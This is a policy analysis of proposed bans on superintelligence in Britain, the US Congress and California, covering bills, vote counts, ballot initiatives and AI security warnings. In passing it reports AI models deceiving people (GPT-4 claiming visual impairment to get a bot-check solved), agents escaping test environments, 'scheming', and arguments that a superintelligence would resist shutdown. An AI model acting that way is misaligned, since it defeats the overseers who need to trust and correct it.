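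Kyle's law did not appear. In his December 2025 article for LabourList, Sobel blamed "competing priorities". Ministers varied in how seriously they appeared to take superintelligence. In a written answer that month, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the possibility "must be taken seriously". In January 2026 the government told Lord Hunt that people were still debating what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). When peers asked about AI in July, the month Burnham took office, a minister did mention new legislation, but it was a "regulation for growth Bill" meant to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

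The break-in at Hugging Face made the lack of a law harder to defend. In a letter of 4 September, published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science and technology committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after such an incident. Four days later ministers turned down Sobel's bill but told reporters they were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Ministers did not explain what those measures might be.

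Some politicians who feared the technology didn't want a ban either. After the warnings from Anthropic's researchers that month, the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, calling for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". He wrote that it should not be "a ban on innovation", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Jones wanted governments to make superintelligence safe, but Sobel's supporters don't believe anyone knows how, so the two groups disagree about the aim of a treaty as well as its details. The Cabinet Office answered the warnings by pointing out that Britain has the world's best-funded AI security institute.

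On 29 November the same institute's directors sent Burnham a much more alarming assessment. The government published the four-page letter the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The directors believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones with little or no human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

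AISI's best quantitative evidence concerns hacking. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can finish on its own, which it found was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the doubling time had fallen to less than five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. This is good evidence of rapid progress in one of the bill's four precursor skills, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, which AISI has not observed. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reported the directors' warning that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. If so, a government that waits for proof could act too late.

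Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, on 30 November. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, two days before. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept:

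- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI should serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes that leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" on these principles at their summit in November 2027. He told MPs that the world couldn't wait until then to act, and AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. But he did not announce a British law to put the guardrails into effect in the meantime.

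His language had moved much closer to that of the ban's supporters. "Humans must always retain control over AI systems" could almost be a summary of Sobel's bill. But if nobody knew how to keep control, the bill would require a developer to stop, while the guardrails would require the developer to be open about the problem and let experts inspect it. A government could accept all four guardrails and still allow its companies to try to build superintelligence.

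The compact would also be weak as law. The G20 works by consensus and its agreements don't bind its members, who include the United States and China. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham would probably have to accept general language to get Trump's signature. A vague compact could still start negotiations on something stronger, but it could also let the government say it was dealing with superintelligence while it put off a law at home. Sobel's bill would put a ban at home before a treaty.

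### How a ban could still become law

The most reliable route to a ban is a government bill. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable, and a bill with their support usually passes within a year. The House of Lords could delay it, but by convention peers don't block measures promised in the governing party's manifesto. Labour's promise of binding regulation would clearly cover compulsory testing. Peers could argue that it doesn't cover a ban, but so many of them have campaigned on superintelligence that the bill might pass more easily in the Lords than in the Commons. The government could adopt Sobel's text, or write a shorter bill and leave technical definitions to later regulations. The main obstacle is that Burnham has not decided to introduce a bill.

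Supporters could instead try to amend a bill already going through Parliament. The obvious choice is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which Sobel attached his proposal for emergency shutdown powers in March. Burnham has promised to pass this bill, which brings data centres under cyber security rules and requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government plans its own amendment, but this would only commit it to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services.

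An amendment is quicker than a new bill, but it has to fit the subject of the bill it changes. A power to shut down a dangerous AI system in a data centre fits a cyber security law fairly well, but a ban on developing superintelligence, with life sentences and a duty to seek a treaty, probably doesn't. Peers might add something like it anyway, because the Lords applies its rules more loosely, and MPs would then have to vote on it. The government could use its majority to remove it. So an amendment is better for forcing a public vote, or for winning a limited shutdown power, than for passing a full ban.

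Emergency legislation is much faster. The government introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020. MPs passed it in one day, 23 March, without a vote against it, and it became law on 25 March. The Act had more than 100 sections and restricted daily life far more than a ban on superintelligence would, so Parliament can pass even a long and severe law within a week. Most of the Act's powers expired after two years unless ministers extended them, and MPs had to renew them every six months. A similar limit could make an emergency ban easier to accept, though a ban that expired would be closer to a pause.

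In 2020, however, ministers wanted the law, the opposition agreed, and people were already dying. AI has not yet caused anything comparable. In the week before Burnham's appearance, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced some of its services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers. He responded with an urgent investigation, a review of the government's defences and a promise to pass the cyber bill. The attack was serious, but people had used AI as a tool, which is a different problem from AI that nobody controls. A disaster that clearly involved loss of control might change opinion very quickly. But if AISI is right that the warning signs may appear late, an emergency law could come after the disaster it was meant to prevent.

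### The majority and the Americans

Labour's Commons majority is large enough for Burnham to pass a ban if he wanted one. Few leaders of democracies with a frontier AI developer have so much control over their legislature. But the majority also protects him from MPs who want him to go further. Roughly 80 Labour MPs would have to rebel and vote with a united opposition to defeat the government. That is about three times as many as had signed ControlAI's much milder statement, and the opposition isn't united on AI.

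However, Britain depends on the United States for most of its advanced AI and much of its AI investment. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, American companies promised to invest about £31 billion in British technology, and the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal. In December the United States suspended the deal over trade disputes, including food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. Ministers therefore have reason to fear a stronger response to a law that threatened American executives with life imprisonment.

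AISI is vulnerable in another way, because most of the companies whose consent it needs for testing are American. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a "delicate path" between keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China and answering louder calls for regulation. AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and a ban would make that partner a possible offender. A law could compel companies to cooperate inside Britain, but it couldn't make them show a British inspector a model that they had built and kept in California.

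These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that a ban is impossible. Sobel's bill would leave most AI alone, including the services British businesses buy and the data centres that run them, so the direct cost would fall mainly on DeepMind and other companies' research teams in Britain. The companies have also started asking for limits. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called it "dangerous and ill-advised" to let a model build its successor with no human involvement, according to Freedom Bunker, and he wants the American Congress to slow the process down. On the same day, the leaders of OpenAI argued for "evolving limits" on how intelligent superintelligence becomes compared with people, Reece reported. The companies want rules that apply to their competitors too, so they might still oppose a law that stopped only the work in London, but they would find it harder to call every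 such limit absurd.

This suggests a compromise that Burnham could plausibly support, although he has not proposed it. Parliament could ban companies from letting AI develop new AI without meaningful human approval, and drop the rest of Sobel's bill. Such a law would make it a crime to violate the Prime Minister's main principle, and it could be one of the narrower security measures that ministers said they were exploring. Britain might well be the first country to pass one. However, companies could still build superintelligence as long as people approved each step, so the law would not ban it.

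## The United States Congress and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

An American ban would do more than a British one, because most of the companies trying to build superintelligence are American. It would also be harder to pass. Burnham has the votes for a British ban, though he hasn't asked for one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are far from having the votes for their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House), which needs the support of either many Republicans or a president who wants the technology built.

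### What the bill would forbid

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that either exceeds human performance across most domains or has the capability to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate. The British draft has only a version of the second criterion, so the American definition would also cover a system that exceeded human performance across most domains but always obeyed its operators.

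The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but its rule on precursors would affect companies soonest. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that these include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits. The rule covers internal use as well as public release, which matters because a company that automated its research would do so on its own computers, possibly months before it sold anything.

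The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI, reportedly any system trained with 10^25 operations or more. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that level, so the bill would stop work on practically every new frontier model. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it. A board of scientists and technical experts would advise the department.

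The sponsors call the pause temporary, but it could easily last years. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it took over agencies that already had staff and buildings. An AI department would have far less to take over, and federal rules often take a year or more to write. A president who disliked the law could nominate a department head who would approve nearly everything, while a president who liked it could let the department write the rules slowly, which would prolong the pause. The permanent ban would still apply either way, but the executive branch would have to enforce it.

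People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company. The British draft allows life imprisonment, but its fine of up to 10% of turnover would leave a large company in business.

The bill would make it American policy to prevent anyone abroad from developing superintelligence, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on this. The domestic ban would not wait for a treaty. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based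 on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the objection about what China would do during the pause.

### Whether it would outlaw today's AI

Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, argued that the bill would criminalise AI that companies already use. His best evidence is the sponsors' September release, which said people had learned over the past few months that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors, so the bill would make today's models illegal if the sponsors have described them correctly.

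One possible defence is that current models only help with research and don't automate it. Schlangen concedes that people could debate whether METR's estimated doubling of Anthropic's pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Taken literally, "automate" might cover a model that carries out one step of AI research without help, and models have done that for some time.

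The rest of the list makes the defence harder. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4, during a safety test, had told a human worker that it was visually impaired so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A model more than three years old therefore already had a capacity to deceive humans. The ban on possession widens the problem, because anyone can download some capable models and run them at home. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that a company wanted to break the law. A hobbyist who had never heard of the rule would probably still be safe from prison.

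The sponsors seem to want to change the most powerful models now in use, but say they want to leave ordinary AI alone. Casar said in the release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or AI, rather than humans, developing new AI. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model once those were removed. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

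Schlangen is right about the wording, however. The text would cover far more than the sponsors describe, and nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to hack without making it worse at programming. The list of precursors also undoes much of the sponsors' narrowing of the definition of superintelligence, since a model nowhere near superintelligence can still be illegal.

The British draft handles this better, because it restricts improvements in dangerous skills, not the skills models already have, and allows AI to do research with human approval. Sanders and Casar could borrow both ideas when they reintroduce their bill. This would be easy and would remove their opponents' simplest argument.

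A broader objection is that pausing nearly all new frontier models would delay some of the benefits of AI, however well the bill was drafted. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, at a time when politicians say they care about affordability. He was responding to the announcement of 3 September, before the sponsors had released the text. Sanders thinks the delay is worth it. In a Senate speech in early December, quoted in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), he allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

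### Who supports it, and when it expires

The bill's lead sponsors are Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing members. No committee was known to have voted on the bill by early December. Most bills never get a committee vote, and Republicans chair the committees in this Congress.

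Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement reported by the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Speaking for himself, the Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. These endorsements weaken the claim that only people who don't understand AI want a ban, but they don't show what most employees think.

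Other people who worry about AI were less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. A ban that doesn't yet have the support of an AI safety group or a leading California progressive will have trouble attracting moderate Republicans.

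Bills that haven't become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so this one will expire on 3 January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce it that month, when it will get a new number, and he will have to find cosponsors again and restart the committee process. The sponsors lose little, because the bill hadn't advanced, and they gain two more years to try to pass it. In September they said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won back both chambers in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

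### The votes a ban would need

A bill needs a majority in both chambers to pass, but the Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate before it can vote. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

Republicans went into the November 2026 midterms with 53 senators and Democrats with 47, counting Sanders and another independent who votes with them. Voters had elected 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats to the House in 2024. The table shows how many Republican votes a ban would need for different numbers of Democratic seats, if every Democrat voted for it.

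| Democratic seats | Republican senators needed to end debate | Republican senators needed to override a veto | Republican representatives needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before the midterms: 47 senators, 215 representatives | 13 | 20 | 75 |
| A bare majority: 51 senators, 218 representatives | 9 | 16 | 72 |
| A very large majority: 55 senators, 250 representatives | 5 | 12 | 40 |

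Democrats were never likely to win enough seats in the midterms to enact a ban without Republican help. To reach 60 senators they had to gain 13 seats. Republicans held only 22 of the 35 seats up for election, and Trump had carried every one of those 22 states except Maine in 2024. To reach 290 in the House, Democrats had to gain 75 seats, and no party had gained that many in a midterm since 1938. A majority is still worth having, because the party that controls a chamber picks the committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote. Democrats with a majority could hold hearings on a ban and make Republicans vote on it.

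The table also overstates the bill's chances, because not every Democrat wants a ban, and the sponsors need one more Republican for each Democrat who votes no. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates have published plans on AI, but the first to act chose regulation. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders unveiled his bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster work on a state law that provides for independent oversight.

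A Senate majority could get around the 60-vote rule in two ways. It could change the rule by a simple majority vote, as both parties have done for judges and other appointments. It could also use budget reconciliation, which needs only 51 votes but is limited to taxes and spending. A heavy tax on very large training runs might qualify, but a criminal ban with prison sentences almost certainly would not. The president could veto a bill passed either way.

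Congress rarely overrides vetoes. In Trump's first term it overrode one of ten, after he rejected the annual defence bill in December 2020. The House voted 322 to 87 to override and the Senate 81 to 13. Many Republicans were willing to defy Trump then, but the bill paid the armed forces and he had only three weeks left in office. Overriding a veto of a superintelligence ban in the middle of his term would require a much bigger change in the party.

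### The White House

Trump has clearly supported superintelligence, although he may not mean by it what Sanders does. In his September speech to the United Nations, he said that "We will only encourage superintelligence" and that he would not rein it in. He also announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, concluded that he didn't know the word had a specific meaning, which seems likely. The renaming also creates a problem for the bill's sponsors, because if the government uses "super intelligence" for all AI, a bill to ban superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI, including chatbots.

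He opposes limits because of competition. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in the same week, adding that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. Supporters of a ban believe that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. Vice President JD Vance had expressed the administration's attitude in February 2025, when he told an international summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

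The administration has taken some steps to address the risks. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up the voluntary model-sharing process. In September he announced plans for an AI Force and an AI "czar" to lead federal policy, ExecutiveGov reported. On 29 September, six days after Sanders unveiled his bill, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

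The accord could either help or delay legislation. Congress might turn the accord's promises into legal duties, which would be easier than starting from nothing because the companies have already accepted them. But Republicans can also cite the accord when voters ask what they are doing about AI. Since the companies signed it in the same month that Sanders, Casar and several AI researchers were demanding a halt, delay seems more likely in the short run. Even if Congress made every promise compulsory, a company with good internal controls and an outside auditor could still legally build superintelligence.

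Sanders thinks a president could change his mind. He recalls that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear weapons treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Senate approved that treaty in 1988 by 93 votes to 5, far more than the two-thirds it needed. Senators who would never have accepted an arms agreement from a left-wing colleague accepted one from Reagan. If Trump agreed on limits with Xi and asked Congress to write them into law, many Republicans would probably follow him, and all the numbers in the table would change. Sanders doubts that Trump understands the issue, and thinks he cares mainly about the economic cost of slowing down.

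### Narrower bills

Bills with support in both parties would impose weaker restrictions. The most developed is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Legisletter's *S. 2938* records a second cosponsor and the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the reported threshold for the pause in the Sanders bill.

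Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, would set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about a system's training and design. The tests would include assessments by outside experts and attempts to break a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers use. Some of the tests would be classified. Nobody could deploy a system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

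The bill would require the department to assess the possibility of superintelligence and prepare ways to contain it, with nationalisation as an option in extreme cases. It would not ban superintelligence. According to Congress Docket, the bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control and "scheming", in which an AI hides its aims from the people in charge of it. If the bill's programme had existed in July, federal investigators with legal powers would have been responsible for investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

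The Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves a gap because it restricts only deployment. A company that used a model only on its own computers, to design the next model, might have to give the government information about it but could continue. Sanders's bill covers this internal use. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could still lead to a ban, because government testers might find a system dangerous and report it to Congress. But AISI's directors have warned that clear signs of self-improvement may come late, and US testers would face the same problem.

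The AI Kill Switch Act also has supporters in both parties. As its title suggests, it is about switching off a dangerous system, so it is closer to Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdown powers than to his ban. A kill switch is easy to explain and costs a company nothing until someone uses it, so the Act may be the easiest of these bills to pass. However, a kill switch works only if the system doesn't resist being shut down, and supporters of a ban argue that a superintelligence would resist.

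In the House, the California Republican Jay Obernolte has published a draft of a much longer bill. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* opens with rules for frontier AI and defines terms including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", which suggest a system of safety plans, incident reports and outside checks. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, citing the agents that had escaped from test environments. The summer's accidents did therefore produce Republican support for action, but for oversight rather than a ban.

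Casar has since called for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Early in November he wrote "Ban RSI" on X, and in an interview released on 11 November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even get Republican support. The idea is close to the compromise that Burnham could plausibly accept in Britain. It also has an advantage over the full bill, because Anthropic's chief executive has also asked Congress to slow self-improvement.

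Casar hasn't published a text. When the podcast asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so his bill would need better wording. He also described the restriction as lasting until people have better control of the situation, which makes it a pause on one precursor in the terms used here. Companies could still pursue superintelligence more slowly with human researchers. But since they expect AI to do more and more of the research, a well-drafted bill restricting only recursive self-improvement might delay superintelligence almost as much as the full ban and draw far fewer objections about chatbots.

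### What could change the count

Congress must pass a few bills every year, and members attach proposals to them that would fail alone. They usually choose the annual defence bill, which Trump would find awkward to veto over a single clause. But the leaders of both chambers and the armed services committees negotiate the final text in private and drop provisions that might stop it from passing. They could keep a requirement for the Pentagon to report on superintelligence, or to keep humans in control of its own systems. A lifetime ban on a private industry's main goal, backed by prison sentences, would be among the first provisions they dropped.

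Congress could take a more modest step by using a spending bill to forbid agencies to fund superintelligence, without making its development a crime. It has done this every year since 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, while privately funded research has remained legal. The clause would need only a sentence or two, and it might attract conservatives who dislike both federal spending and AI companies. It would be a symbolic first, though, because private investors pay for almost all frontier AI.

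A worse accident could change votes in Congress much faster. Congress passed the Patriot Act, a long and controversial surveillance law, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with only one senator voting against it. But the president strongly supported that law, and agencies had wanted many of its powers for years. The first law after an AI disaster would probably use whatever text was ready and acceptable to the White House, which at present means text requiring testing, incident reports or a kill switch. Sanders's bill would also be ready, which is a reason to introduce it now. However, Trump could blame the disaster on bad security or a foreign power and conclude that America needed to build AI faster.

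Public anger about data centres is pushing some Republicans towards the sponsors' position. In November voters approved 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres, according to Giella, and Sanders told the Senate that this was "an unmistakable message". Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on very little, have both campaigned against data centres, and in September they attended the same conference on AI. The Senate has also shown that it will oppose the AI industry, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But people oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise as well as fears for humanity, and a senator can address the first three concerns without banning superintelligence. The vote on state laws was about who may regulate AI, and many of the 99 would vote against a ban.

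The surest way to remove the veto is to change the president. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from winning another. AI is likely to be a bigger issue in 2028 than in any earlier election, and Axios took Sanders's bill as a sign that he sees an audience for much more aggressive policy. Sanders will be 87 by then, so someone else will probably be the candidate who tests whether voters want such a policy. A president who won on a promise to ban superintelligence could sign a bill within days of taking office, but would first need the support of 60 senators, or of a majority willing to change the Senate's rules. Unless Trump changes his mind or Congress overrides him, the earliest the United States could have a federal ban is early 2029.

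## American states as possible first movers

No state legislator appears to have filed or announced a bill to ban superintelligence or pause the training of frontier models. A state could still act before Congress, because a state law needs neither 60 votes in the U.S. Senate nor the signature of a president who wants the technology built.

California matters far more than the other 49 states. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are based in Silicon Valley. The main exception is xAI, now part of Elon Musk's Texas-based SpaceX. California could pass the first ban that binds major developers, while a ban in a state like Vermont would only set a precedent.

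In September, the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reported that Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, had called to "ban self-improving AI". California's state legislators have asked for less. At an October hearing, they questioned company executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). They usually restrict how people use AI rather than its development. For example, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill to stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss staff.

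### What the state laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a law similar to California's, CalMatters reports. A company could build superintelligence without breaking any of these laws, as long as it published its plans and reported its incidents.

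California's law is also narrow. Developers have to report an incident only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the law probably didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The penalties are civil, according to a summary by the Governor of California (2025).

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but he now wants both. On 18 November 2026 he published recommendations from state agencies and four outside experts. Under these, the state would set minimum safety standards, independent evaluators would test models throughout training and use, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to report critical incidents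 within 48 hours, down from 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The recommendation closest to a ban would let California limit recursive self-improvement. Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how much of their computing power went to AI systems doing AI research, and that the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. If the law let officials set the cap at zero, they could forbid automated AI research without a new law. That would be close to the ban on self-improving AI that Khanna called for, but it would not forbid superintelligence itself, and the state might never use the power.

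Whether the cap becomes law depends largely on Xavier Becerra, the Democrat elected governor in November. During the campaign, his spokesperson promised "firm guardrails" against AI that "operates beyond human oversight" but didn't say whether Becerra would adopt the recommendations Newsom had ordered, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). After the recommendations came out, Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiblin points out that Becerra also welcomed the proposals on standards and independent checks but didn't mention the cap.

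Becerra has some freedom to act because he won largely without help from unions and other influential organisations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Becerra prepares to take helm as governor with few political debts* (2026). But he also faces large deficits and the worst unemployment rate in the country. California gets nearly half of its personal income tax from the top 1% of earners, according to Associated Press' *Billionaire tax proposal in California is on track to qualify* (2026), and AI has made many of them richer. Becerra opposed the billionaire tax, so he may also hesitate over a law that could drive away AI companies, whose loss would probably hurt California more than Britain.

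### Acting until Congress can

Wiblin thinks California may be the most important government in the world for AI over the next year. He believes AI could start doing essentially all the work of designing its successors by summer 2027, and wants limits in force within nine months. Congress is unlikely to manage that. Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, too few to override a presidential veto. In California, the governor and the legislature broadly agree on AI safety, the speaker of the Assembly calls it a top priority, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses. He argues that California should therefore slow AI self-improvement now and give Congress time to catch up.

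This is a good argument for California to move first, but it depends on his early date for the full automation of research. If that is several years away, Congress will have time to act and the companies will have time to leave. It is also an argument for slowing AI down, which a cap would do without a permanent ban.

California could miss Wiblin's deadline too. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, but a law they pass in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. Democrats have enough seats to pass one if few of them defect. The governor could also call a special session, where a simple majority is enough, but the law would take effect about three months after the session ended. If Becerra called one in January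 and legislators finished in March, their law would take effect in late June, just as Wiblin's danger period began.

A ban could use the same procedures, though it would need a sponsor. State Senator Scott Wiener, the obvious candidate, wrote both Senate Bill 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, but he has won a seat in Congress and plans to introduce AI safety legislation there. A serious accident might quickly produce other sponsors. Wiblin expects that campaigners would then rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence" because it is easy to explain.

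### Putting a ban to the voters

Californians can also make law without the legislature through a citizens' initiative, in which supporters write a proposal and collect signatures to put it to a statewide vote. A new statute needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and an amendment to the state constitution needs 8%. For the 2026 ballot, those thresholds were 546,651 and 874,641 signatures (CalMatters, *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids*, 2026; CBS News, *California billionaire tax proposal clears signature hurdle for November ballot*). The 2028 thresholds will depend on the number of votes cast for governor in November 2026.

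California's next regular ballot is on 7 November 2028. An initiative must qualify by 29 June 2028, 131 days before the vote, and officials need time before that to check the signatures. Campaigns have 180 days to collect signatures, so supporters of a ban would probably have to file their text in 2027, though they could start sooner. *Effort to repeal California's top-two 'jungle' primary system* (Gotta, 2026) reports that another campaign got permission in July 2026 to gather signatures for 2028. The governor could also call a special election before November 2028.

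Paying for signatures would be a problem. The Associated Press reports that they typically cost about $15 each, so meeting the 2026 thresholds would cost about $8 million for a statute and about $13 million for an amendment, before any advertising. Campaigns also collect extra signatures because officials reject some. The union behind the billionaire tax filed more than 1.55 million, which would cost about $23 million at $15 each. Even the signatures for a statute would cost several times the £1 million that ControlAI was trying to raise.

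Opponents could put a milder measure on the same ballot. When the charity Common Sense Media proposed an initiative on children's use of AI, OpenAI filed a rival that largely repeated existing law. Under both texts, the measure with more "yes" votes would win. The two sides later merged their proposals, but a company facing a ban could also file a milder rival, and voters might prefer the version that sounded more moderate.

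In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, reviewed a proposed initiative on frontier AI. The measure would have created a California AI Safety Commission to regulate companies above a certain size that did substantial AI research in the state. A ban could define the companies it covers in the same way and use a similar commission to enforce it.

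A ban that voters approved in November 2028 would take effect in December, about a month before a new president could sign a federal one. But drafting mistakes would be harder to fix than in an ordinary law, because legislators can't change an initiative statute without another public vote unless its text allows them to. Definitions of superintelligence will probably need changing. Few of the other states that matter allow such initiatives. New York has no citizens' initiative, and Illinois allows one only for changes to its legislature.

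### Congress and the courts

Congress could override, or pre-empt, a state ban. If a federal law reserved the regulation of frontier AI to the federal government, a Californian ban would fail however carefully it was written. Congress has passed no such law, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against pre-emption. Wiblin says people in Washington think pre-emption is practically impossible before the new Congress meets in January, and he expects it to be difficult afterwards because voters are angry about AI.

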